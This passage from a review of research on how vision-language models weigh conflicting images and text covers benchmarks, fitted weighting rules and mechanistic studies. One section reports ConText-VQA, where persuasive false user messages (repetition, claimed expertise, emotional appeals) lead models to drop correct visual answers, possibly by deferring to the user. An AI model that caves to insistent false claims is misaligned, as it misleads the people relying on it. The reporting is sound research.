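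### Equations, graphs and harder questions

The preference can also change with the difficulty of the question. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, tested five models on 1,729 conflicts in mathematics, science and photo description. They changed the texts by rules or by hand rather than with a language model. For example, they replaced one root of a polynomial, reversed the sign of every coefficient in a function so that a convex curve became concave, or reversed a spatial relation in a photo's description.

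Their measure is the percentage of answers that follow the picture minus the percentage that follow the text. They counted only questions a model had answered correctly when the picture and text agreed.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a graph connected? | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 |
| Is a function convex? | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 |
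| What are a polynomial's roots? | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 |
| Science questions | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 |
| Photo descriptions | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 |

Within several tasks, models relied more on the text for easy questions and more on the picture as the questions became harder. They mostly used the equation for polynomials of degree 1, such as x − 3, and increasingly used the plot from degree 2 upwards. For the largest graphs, with 32 or more connections, most models relied on the picture alone.

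The OpenAI models' preference for the plot makes sense for polynomials, because the plots mark the roots in red, while finding them from an equation takes algebra. GPT-4o found the roots in 98.8% of cases from the plot and in 34.7% from the equation. The other tasks fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o judged convexity about equally well from the formula (94.1%) and from the plot (92.5%), but strongly preferred the formula. With photo descriptions, it was much more accurate from the text alone than from the photo alone, yet slightly preferred the photo. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that the preference comes partly from how difficult each source is for a model and partly from other biases.

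The graph results for the two Qwen models need particular caution. A model that answers "connected" for every graph will get about half of the original questions right, and only those graphs remain in the analysis. Because the researchers altered the text but not the picture, the model's unchanged answer then always counts as following the picture, even if the model used neither. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2-VL-72B answered only 53.1% and 53.9% of the original graph questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so their apparent preference for the picture may be no more than a tendency to give the same answer.

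### False text that argues its case

In these tests the false text is usually a plain statement. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, ConText-VQA, in which the text is written to persuade the model. The researchers showed eleven models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photos and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. For each one, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro argue for it in four ways: by repeating the claim, giving reasons, claiming expertise or appealing to emotion.

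For instance, one photo shows a bird in flight, and the false answer is that the bird is sitting. The message that gives reasons cites a lack of motion blur and folded wings. In the message that claims expertise, a supposed data scientist says their image analysis tools have confirmed that the bird is sitting.

After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 84.6%, followed by GPT-4o at 69.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 27.4% and GPT-4o mini to 16.3%. The researchers then sent up to three more messages about the questions that a model still answered correctly, but most of the decline came after the first message. By the end, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 79.4% and GPT-4o mini at 12.0%.

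The most damaging type of argument varied by model. GPT-4o fell to 26.4% after simple repetition but stayed at or above 79% against the other three approaches. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable to a message that gave reasons, which reduced it to 10.5%, compared with 59.3% after repetition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that repetition is especially effective against closed models, but this was clearly true of only two of the four they tested.

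Telling the closed models to examine the image carefully and answer in line with it raised their average accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points. All models ran with their thinking mode off, so the results do not show how they would do if they reasoned before answering.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues, who presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, interpret the results as text overriding clear visual evidence. But the false text also comes from the user, so a model that gives in when the user insists may be deferring to the user, whatever the modality of the message. GPT-4o's collapse under repetition alone fits this explanation well, and the researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may play a part. Sending the same claim as a picture of a handwritten note would help separate deference from a preference for text. The benchmark also has no true messages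 as a control.

### The same words as text and as a picture

Words can also be part of a picture. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels, classified the apple as an iPod. Because the object and the conflicting word were in the same photo, it would be misleading to count this as a case of an image overriding text, or the reverse.

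As the example shows, tests that pair a photograph with a description vary content as well as modality. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim kept the content the same by giving 13 models the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of that text.

The passages contradict what a model already believes, which acts as its prior. To find this belief, the researchers asked each question five times without any passage and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then showed a passage that supports another answer and counted how often the model adopted it in all three of its replies. The gap between the formats is:

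gap = (rate of following the image − rate of following the text) ÷ (sum of the two rates) × 100

A gap of +20 could mean that a model follows 60% of the passages shown as images and 40% of those given as text. A gap of 0 means the format makes no difference, and a negative gap means the model follows text more often.

In a second test, the model received a text passage and an image of a different passage, each supporting a different false answer. Lee and colleagues tried both the image first and the text first, and swapped which passage appeared as an image so that neither format always had the more convincing one. The false passages came from two datasets, ConflictQA, where a language model wrote them from scratch, and NQ-Swap, where they are real passages with only the name that answers the question changed.

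| Model | ConflictQA: one passage | ConflictQA: image first | ConflictQA: text first | NQ-Swap: one passage | NQ-Swap: image first | NQ-Swap: text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +79.4 | +84.6 | +22.6 | +4.3 | +19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +1.8 | +63.4 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | +9.8 | +4.4 | −19.1 | −14.7 | +6.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.1 | −69.0 | +73.8 | +3.8 | +33.1 | +29.5 |
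| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | +58.8 | +3.4 | −47.3 | +21.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna, 7B) | −9.2 | −95.5 | −94.9 | −34.2 | −78.8 | −75.7 |

With one passage, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often on each dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a large gap of 42.9, which means it adopted the passage two and a half times as often when it came as an image. For most open models, the gap was only a few points.

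When both formats were present, their order often decided which one a model followed. Reversing the order changed the preferred modality for eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Most of the Qwen and InternVL models followed whichever source came last, so position seems to have influenced them more than modality. Phi-3.5 showed the opposite pattern in the test by Deng and colleagues, where text had more influence when it came first. If a test uses only one order, a preference for a position in the prompt can easily look like a preference for a modality.

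Preferences also depended on the dataset. When the image came first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly preferred the text on ConflictQA but preferred the image on NQ-Swap. Lee and colleagues suspect that format has more influence when the competing passages differ more, since the two passages in NQ-Swap are almost identical apart from the answer.

They conclude that a modality preference is better seen as an artifact of the test setup than as a fixed property of the model. The evidence supports this for most of the 13 models. But in all six conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards images and both LLaVA models leaned towards text. The size of these preferences still varied widely across conditions, from 4 to 85 points for Claude.

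Part of the difference between models may come from how they prepare images. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL divide images the way LLaVA does, its one-passage gap on NQ-Swap moved from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The reverse change hardly affected LLaVA. LLaVA's method may simply have made the words harder for Qwen to read, in which case Qwen misread the page rather than giving images a different weight.

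The results do not refute the earlier findings about photographs, because this study used no photographs. They matter most for agents that may receive the same document as page text, a scan or a screenshot. The format can affect an agent's answers even when the sources do not contradict each other. In a test with 170 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better answers when the relevant passage was an image in the middle of nine irrelevant text passages than when it was also text.

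Fine-tuning only partly reduced the instability. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicts in which the correct response was to reject a misleading image. On ConflictQA, the gap fell from 73.8 to 52.0 when the text came first, but barely changed when the image came first, from −69.0 to −67.1. The model still usually followed whichever source came last. It followed correct images no less often than before, so the training did not cause a general distrust of images.

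Other remedies mostly shifted the preference instead of balancing it. Training on pairs of better and worse answers strengthened the preference for text when the image came first, moving the gap from −68.9 to −88.1. Steering the model's internal activity towards text had a similar side effect. An instruction to consider both sources helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than fine-tuning did, bringing its gaps to −17.5 and +45.7. But the same instruction raised GPT-5.4's gap when the image came first from 1.8 to 71.3.

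### When following the text is reasonable

All these tests count how often a model follows each source, but that count alone doesn't show which source it should have followed. In ConText-VQA, the picture is always right. In the two-passage test by Lee and colleagues, both passages are false, and the correct answer is the one the model gave before it saw either passage. A model with no preference between image and text could therefore be wrong every time.

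Following the text may be the better policy in ordinary use. Suppose that 95% of the descriptions a model sees are true, and that it reads 85% of photos correctly, about what Qwen2-VL-7B achieved on everyday photos. In 1,000 cases, it will misread a photo that has a true description about 143 times and correctly read a photo that has a false description about 43 times. If it cannot detect which photos it has misread, it should follow the description whenever the two disagree, which will be right in about three out of four of those cases. The same policy is always wrong on a benchmark where every description is false.

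A ratio of 50% doesn't establish good judgement either. A model could reach it by choosing at random, by following the text on every question about sentiment and the picture on every question about sport, or by choosing the more reliable source each time in a test where the text and the picture are each more reliable half the time. *Beyond Fixed Biases* (2026) therefore separates a model's stable preference from its uncertainty about each source in each case.

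The models in these tests also usually had no information about who wrote the description or how often such descriptions are wrong. To test whether a model gives a source the weight it deserves, researchers have to vary the source's reliability, as Ernst and Banks did with sight.

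## Blurred images and scrambled text

In October 2026, Barua and colleagues blurred images and scrambled text by set amounts to vary their reliability, and measured how far each change moved a model between two conflicting answers. They then tried to predict which answer the model would prefer when both the image and the text were degraded.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier experiment with simple coloured shapes in *When Modalities Conflict*. They made the pictures harder by shrinking a shape, partly hiding it or surrounding it with others. They made the text harder by replacing a plain statement of a square's colour with a clue, such as that it matches a morpho butterfly's wings. They then measured the entropy of the model's answer when it was given only the picture or only the text. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it puts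 most of it on one.

All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, followed the text less often as they became more uncertain about it relative to the picture. They differed in their balance point, the difference in uncertainty at which a model follows each source equally often. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL, mainly because more of the pictures were easy for it. But Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for pictures, since it kept following them even when the text was considerably easier.

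These curves don't show how a model arrives at its answer. A smooth curve over many questions could come from a model that always follows the source it is more confident in, or from one that adds up the evidence from both. Barua and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the two.

### Thirty-six versions of each conflict

The dataset has 2,765 conflicts between images and text: 1,000 involve scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photos and 765 real-world scenes such as streets. In one, a scanned invoice is numbered 100001, but the accompanying text gives the number as 52479. In another, a photo shows a green traffic light, but the text describes all the lights as red. The texts for the documents and photos came from the study by Deng and colleagues, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote those for the real-world scenes.

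The team tested four small open models from 2025 and 2026: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They first resized all the pictures to about the same number of pixels, because the scanned documents were about fifteen times larger than the photos. They then applied six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels. For the text, they replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words with random words from other passages in the same dataset. Combining every level of blur with every level of word replacement gives 36 versions of each conflict.

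For every version, they compared the probabilities of the two answers given the question alone, the question and text, the question and picture, and all three together. They expressed each comparison as log-odds, which are positive when the text's answer is more probable and negative when the picture's is.

Blurring the picture made all four models rely more on the text, and replacing words in the text made them rely more on the picture. Their initial balance between the two and the speed of the shift depended on the task. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B relied more on the picture for scanned documents and more on the text for real-world scenes. Even the lightest blur made it rely more on the text for the documents, probably because blur makes small print illegible. The shift was more gradual on the other two datasets.

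### A rule with two weights

The rule that Barua and colleagues fitted is the additive rule with a weight in front of each source:

log-odds with both inputs = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The evidence from a source is the log-odds with that source alone, minus the prior. It varies with the question and the level of damage. The two weights are the same for all questions in a dataset, so the rule has only two numbers to fit for each model-dataset pair.

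The team fitted them to the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the log-odds for new questions in the other 25 versions, where the picture was blurred and the text was scrambled. This is a demanding test because the fit never included a case with both kinds of damage. The team scored the predictions with R squared, the share of the variation in the log-odds that a prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

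| Model | Two fitted weights | Follow the more confident source | Both weights fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.852 | 0.609 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.800 | 0.452 | 0.477 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.692 | 0.472 | 0.504 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.860 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

Following the more confident source is the worst rule for every model, 0.22 to 0.35 worse than the fitted rule. The weaker source therefore still affects the result, as it should. Fixing both weights at 1 is 0.14 to 0.32 worse than the fitted rule, so these models combine their own evidence consistently, but not in the calibrated way.

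More complicated rules hardly improved the predictions. Letting the influence of the text depend on how strongly the picture favoured an answer added at most 0.001. A random forest, a flexible method that can pick up almost any pattern in the three measurements, improved on the two weights by at most 0.015 when all 36 versions were available for fitting. Giving the prior its own weight also made little difference, but that weight was unusually low for Qwen3.5-4B, at 0.53 to 0.66 of full strength. For the other three models, it was close to full strength or slightly above.

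The rule also fitted larger versions of three of the models, with scores from 0.76 to 0.87. The largest had 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much bigger models behind commercial agents. The scores measure how well the rule predicts log-odds rather than final choices. When the two answers are almost equally likely, a prediction can be close to the true log-odds and still fall on the wrong side of zero.

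### New kinds of damage

If the weights are a property of the model, they should still hold when the inputs are degraded in a different way. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out a growing share of each picture's pixels and by having a language model weaken the text while keeping it grammatical. For a photo of a skier, the original text describes the brand name Rossignol as clearly visible on the skis. Later versions mention partial lettering, then well-known French equipment, and the last describes only the icy slope and the red gates.

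The researchers measured the evidence from each source again but kept the old weights. The resulting predictions scored within 0.021 of those made with weights fitted to the new damage. Refitting changed the ratio of text weight to image weight by less than 10% in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, including those with the larger models.

The weights transferred across kinds of damage within one dataset but could differ considerably between datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, had a ratio of 1.06 on scanned documents and 1.45 on everyday photos. Weights measured on everyday photos therefore cannot be relied on to predict how an agent will handle invoices.

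Other experiments suggest that the additive rule may not describe every task. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six models for the position of a marker on a ruler. A picture showed the marker as a blob, and a sentence gave a range for its position. The blur of the blob and the width of the range varied. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the sentence, but the weight rose only 11 to 82% as steeply as it would for an ideal observer.

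Their models could have given answers between the two sources, yet 39 to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 can therefore come from a model that copies the text most of the time and reads the picture the rest of the time. This problem affects Barua and colleagues less because they predict probabilities for individual questions. But an agent that must act on one answer will still follow one source completely, even if its probabilities reflect both.

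*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* reports evidence from some larger models, also based on numerical estimates. GPT-5 Mini estimated the distance between the two ends of a path almost perfectly from a written description, but much less accurately from a picture. Given both, it still gave the picture too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers were more accurate than a reliability-weighted average of its separate estimates, and a non-linear rule predicted them better than any weighted average did.

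### How text can win in a model that favours images

Qwen3.5-4B gives text 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images on the three datasets. You could not tell this by counting its answers, because text contributes more to the result on two of the datasets. The figures below are averages for clean inputs, regardless of the direction of the evidence.

| | Scanned documents | Everyday photos | Real-world scenes |
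|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence | 4.36 | 6.13 | 4.77 |
| Image evidence | 3.03 | 3.01 | 1.65 |
| Text evidence ÷ image evidence | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Text weight | 0.542 | 0.426 | 0.477 |
| Image weight | 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.707 |
| Weighted text evidence | 2.36 | 2.61 | 2.27 |
| Weighted image evidence | 2.48 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Weighted text ÷ weighted image | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.94 |

For real-world scenes, the text starts with almost three times as much evidence as the picture, and it still contributes nearly twice as much after weighting. With the small prior of −0.10 included, the rule gives average log-odds of about 1.0 for the text's answer, or a probability of 73%. For scanned documents, the text's initial lead is smaller, and the weights just cancel it.

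With both weights at 1, the same evidence would give the text's answer a probability of about 82% for documents and 95% for each of the other two datasets. The model already favours images more than a calibrated one would, so the fact that it follows the text on real-world scenes is not a reason to increase the influence of images.

The text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence for all four models on all three datasets. Barua and colleagues therefore attribute much of the "blind faith in text" in earlier studies to the strength of the text evidence. Gemma3-4B followed the text more than Qwen3.5-4B did, although Gemma3-4B weighted text and images nearly equally on two datasets and favoured text only modestly on the third. GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text only 0.56 to 0.65 times as heavily as images, yet the weighted text evidence was still larger on every dataset.

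Part of the text's advantage comes from pictures that the models misread. The models favoured the intended answer in 92 to 96% of cases when given only the text, but in 69 to 91% when given only the picture. A misread picture can add evidence for the text's answer, which lowers the average strength of the image evidence. Some of the apparent misreadings may be due to ambiguous pictures or poor labels.

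In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that models relied more on pictures as problems involving equations and graphs became harder. The harder text may have supplied weaker evidence at the same weight, or the weight itself may have changed. Measuring each source alone at every level of difficulty could separate the evidence from the weights here too and show which happened.

### False documents in GIB-200K

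Basavaraj and Chandel fitted the same kind of weights to an older set of models. Their benchmark, GIB-200K, contains 200,000 questions about photos, divided equally among objects, attributes such as colour, and spatial relations. A model may receive a correct document, a false one, or a correct one mixed with up to twenty false ones. The photos can also be blurred or cropped.

Basavaraj and Chandel addressed a statistical problem that affects such weights. Every measurement of a single source contains some noise, and noise in a regression's inputs pulls the fitted weights towards zero. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders, which let them estimate the noise from the differences between the two orders and correct for it. In a simulation with true weights of 0.7 for images and 1.6 for text, ordinary regression returned 0.45 and 1.20 on average, while their method returned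 0.70 and 1.64.

Barua and colleagues did not apply this correction, but as a check they refit their weights to averages over many questions. The strong preference for images in Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash remained, but some smaller preferences did not. For example, the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had favored text on real-world scenes, fell from 1.44 to 1.09.

The four models in the GIB-200K study answered 92.5 to 94.2% of questions correctly with a clean photo and a correct document. Their weights, and their behaviour when the document was false, differed much more:

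| | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image weight | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Text weight | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Text weight ÷ image weight | 0.680 | 0.937 | 1.229 | 1.322 |
| Correct answers abandoned for a false document | 34.8% | 47.9% | 62.3% | 71.4% |

No model had the ideal weight of 1 for either source. InternVL3 favoured images about as strongly as Qwen3.5-4B did in the other study, but it still lost more than a third of its correct answers when the document contained false information. Unlike Barua and colleagues, Basavaraj and Chandel do not report whether their weights predict answers in conditions that were not used to fit them.

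They call the share in the last row the Grounding Illusion Score. It measures how often a model switches to the false claim when the document is wrong, counting only questions that the model answers correctly with a correct document. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 34.1% on 500 of the questions, so the effect is not limited to small open models.

The test doesn't show that the original answers had no basis in the photo, although the name suggests it. With the odds from the gate example, 4 to 1 for the photo and 9 to 1 for the text, a calibrated model given a correct document would favor the right answer by 36 to 1, partly because of the photo. Given a false document, the text would outweigh the photo and the model would switch, so the score would count its first answer as an illusion. The score does show how much damage a false document can do.

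### Swapping the picture and the claim

A model may also repeat a false claim because it tends to give that answer anyway. To check for this, Basavaraj and Chandel grouped their questions into 816 flip pairs. For instance, one question in a pair might have a photo of a bus and a document that says "truck", while the other has a photo of a truck and a document that says "bus". A model that follows text will answer "truck" and then "bus", and one that follows images will do the reverse. A model that prefers the answer "truck" will give it both times.

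| | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the text both times | 15% | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| Followed the image both times | 52% | 47% | 19% | 16% |
| Gave the same answer both times | 32.8% | 35.0% | 40.6% | 27.9% |

Basavaraj and Chandel interpret the last row as a bias toward certain answers, whatever their source. This would explain why, in a test run in only one direction, such a bias can look like trust in text. However, a model without this bias could produce the same pattern if some photos are clearer than others. It might answer "truck" both times because it follows the document when the bus in the photo is hard to make out, and follows the photo when the truck is obvious.

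LLaVA-1.6 followed the text about 61% of the time over both halves of the pairs. By a rough calculation, if it did so independently in each half, with no preference for any answer, it would repeat itself in 2 × 0.61 × 0.39, or about 48% of pairs. The observed 40.6% is lower, and the other three models also repeated themselves less often than this calculation predicts. Favourite answers may still contribute, because pairs differ in difficulty, but the row gives at most an upper limit on their effect.

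The study's small scale is another reason for caution. Basavaraj and Chandel ran only 2,000 of the 200,000 questions. To save memory, they quantised three of the four models, storing each number inside them in four bits, and did not compare the results with full-precision versions. They used one graphics card for all their work with the open models. They have released their code and the individual answers, so others can check the calculations.

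### Clear sources and credible sources

Barua and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with a rule whose weights they fit, so they cannot predict what weights a new model will have or say what weights it should have. They do not claim that the models are rational.

The experiment also differs somewhat from ordinary use, because it compares the probabilities of two supplied answers without letting the model reason first. When the models could reason before choosing between the same two answers, their choice agreed with the log-odds in 75 to 82% of the cases where the model was consistent. Agreement rose to between 82 and 94% among the third of cases with the strongest log-odds. All the questions were also designed as conflicts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models combine sources that agree, where the main danger is counting the same evidence twice.

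The larger gap is that credibility goes untested. Blur and scrambled words make a source harder to read, and the weakened passages make it less specific. Under this rule, a crisp forgery of an invoice would still count as much stronger evidence than a smudged original. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) also varies legibility, with four levels each for images and text that support different answers. Neither design varies how often a source has been right before.

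Basavaraj and Chandel tested a safeguard that asks each question again without the document and, if the answer changes, uses the answer from the photo alone. A changed answer does not show which source is wrong, so the safeguard can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With false documents, it raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 44% to about 74%, but with correct documents and heavily blurred photos, it lowered accuracy from 97% to about 50%.

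A user who knows which source is faulty could tell the model, but small models do not reliably follow such instructions. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin et al., 2026) tested three small models by telling them to answer from the image and then changing the image. If a purple frog becomes orange while the caption still calls it green, the answer should change from "purple" to "orange". In 9 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least a quarter of the initially correct answers failed this test. When the models were told to follow the text instead, fewer than a quarter failed in every combination.

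Barua and colleagues also tested two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma3-4B. In the study by Dassen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B without instructions gave the image's answer in 70% of conflicts on one benchmark and 16% on another. Dassen and colleagues did not measure the strength of each source separately, so differences in the evidence could explain much of this gap, even if the weight the model gave each source didn't change between benchmarks.

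An experiment on credibility would keep the claim equally clear and change the reasons to believe it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this with text alone. A model reads a group conversation in which four sources give numerical estimates. One is the source under test, and zero to three of the others share its position. The researchers vary how that source presents its estimate, including with statistics that could not have come from the study it describes. They also vary whether it discloses a conflict of interest and whether it speaks with authority.

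They measure the source's influence as:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 40, the source says 60 and the model answers 45, the source's influence is 0.25. A model should give the source less influence when its statistics are impossible, even if they are presented fluently. The experiment with blurred pictures could include the same manipulation by attaching a record of past accuracy to the camera or to the writer of the text. If a model took the record into account, its preference would shift even though the picture and the text were as legible as before.

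## Where inside a model the conflict is settled

Weights fitted to a model's answers describe how it combines an image with text, but not which parts of the model combine them. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looks for those parts in two open models with nearly opposite preferences. On its dataset CLEVR-CONFLICT, which pairs images with statements that contradict them, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

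Models of this kind consist of an image encoder, a bridge and a language model. The encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and the bridge converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The patches and the words then pass side by side through the language model's layers. A model with seven billion parameters has about thirty layers. Each layer updates the state at every position in two steps. First, attention heads copy information between positions, for example from a patch of the picture to the end of the question. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The model computes its next word from the state at the last position after the last layer.

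### Reading a model's leaning and swapping its activity

Researchers use a technique called the logit lens to see which answer a model leans towards partway through its computation. They take the state at the last position after, say, layer 15 and apply the step that normally turns the final state into a word. This shows the layer at which a leaning becomes visible, but not what caused it.

Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause its answer. Researchers might run a model once with both the caretaker's message and the photo of the closed gate, then again with the photo alone, and save the model's internal activity from the second run. They then repeat the first run but replace one component's output with the saved version. If the answer changes from "open" to "closed", that component carried information that affected the choice. Both techniques require access to a model's internal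 activity, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Gemini or Claude.

In the CLEVR-CONFLICT study, patching showed that visual information begins to influence the answer at the bridge. The logit lens showed that LLaVA's answer stabilized around the middle layers, while the answer favored in Qwen flipped sharply in the late ones. Replacing the MLP output in the layers where each model's answer stabilized changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The study attributes this gap to the mechanism being concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA.

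These two percentages have very different bases, because Qwen rarely followed the text. If every answer followed either the image or the text, the replacement changed the answer in about 14% of all conflicts for Qwen and 21% for LLaVA. LLaVA would still follow the text in about seven out of ten conflicts.

Further tests showed that the MLP is necessary but not sufficient for the model to favor the text over the image. It reinforces the language-based answer only when a conflicting text has already activated that answer. The findings also held for everyday photos from the COCO collection.

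### Heads for the image, the caption and the instruction

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied individual attention heads. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four seven-billion-parameter models either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Each question has a correct answer because it names a modality.

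When the caption and the picture conflicted, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting the caption than the picture, the reverse of "blind faith in text". Qwen2.5-VL usually reported whichever the question asked for, but on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, it named the picture's content correctly in only 34.5% of conflicts.

To find out why models fail, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state. With photos from the Pascal VOC collection, probes identified the content of both the picture and the caption with high accuracy after the early layers. By the final layers, another probe detected almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The models therefore had information about both sources and about the conflict.

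Pictures and captions differed in how strongly they shaped the model's internal states. Hua and colleagues sorted these states into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures or the captions more closely. The more closely the clusters matched the modality the question asked about, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and questions.

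The team then multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10. Some heads, which they call promotion heads, always favoured the answer from the same source, either the picture or the caption. Others, called router heads, favoured whichever modality the question asked about. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the output of one head of each kind is multiplied by ten.

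| Head | Question about | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | picture | +3.5 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| Router | caption | +6.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −4.9 |
| Image promotion | picture | +4.6 | +12.9 | +10.1 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Image promotion | caption | −31.0 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −18.6 | −34.6 |
| Caption promotion | picture | −18.3 | −9.7 | −7.0 | −18.0 | −19.1 |
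| Caption promotion | caption | +10.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +8.6 | +17.5 |

Strengthening the image head raises scores on questions about pictures by at most 13 points and lowers scores on captions by up to 35. Strengthening the router head has much milder side effects, and it works on datasets other than the one where the team found the head. Even with the router head strengthened, Qwen2.5-VL gets more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong.

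A router head helps only if the instruction names a modality. It doesn't help, for example, when a dispatcher asks whether the rear gate is open without saying whether to believe the photo or the message.

### Swings from layer to layer

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at every layer in their experiment with coloured shapes and butterfly clues. They counted a swing each time the leading answer switched between the picture's answer and the text's.

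They compared conflicts near a model's balance point with conflicts in which one source was clearly easier. Their scale for relative uncertainty is:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − picture entropy) ÷ (text entropy + picture entropy)

The scale runs from −2, when the model is uncertain only about the picture, to +2, when it is uncertain only about the text. Conflicts within 0.5 of the balance point counted as ambiguous. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 swings in ambiguous conflicts and 0.71 in clear ones, and the other five models also averaged more swings in ambiguous conflicts. When the text described a different object and so did not contradict the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged only 0.35 swings.

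When a picture of a shape was paired with an easy text, the model favoured the text from early on. When the text was hard, it ended up favouring the picture. With a text of medium difficulty, the two answers stayed almost level through many layers.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the swings as internal hesitation, which they think explains why models split their choices near the balance point. But if each layer adds a little to the scores of both answers, the higher-scoring answer will often change when the scores are close, even without a separate process of hesitation. Showing that the swings themselves affect the final answer would take a patching experiment.

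A model may detect a conflict in one place and resolve it in another. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a conflict signal can be read from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and that the attention patterns associated with detection and resolution diverge at different stages of the model.

### When the picture contradicts the model's memory

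A picture can also conflict with what a model learned in training, even when the prompt contains no misleading text. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma3-12B gave it almost 100%. With the picture, those figures fell to 17% and 0.02%. Over more than 430 scenes per model, the usual completion prevailed in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3.

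LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-v1.6, the model family that followed the image in only 9.2% of the CLEVR-CONFLICT items. These models thus tend to follow text in the prompt over an image, but an image over their memory. A single setting that favors language over vision cannot explain both results.

In these models, attention mostly favoured the picture's answer, while the MLPs more often favoured the remembered one. Both tendencies were strongest in the last layers. The 20 attention heads that most favoured the picture's answer directed about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with under 30% for the 20 heads that most favoured memory. Ortu and colleagues could shift the balance between picture and memory by reducing the first group's attention to the picture and increasing the second group's attention to the text.

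The CLEVR-CONFLICT study also links the MLPs to language-based answers, but in that study LLaVA settled the conflict around its middle layers rather than near the end. Where a conflict becomes visible seems to depend on both the kind of conflict and the model.

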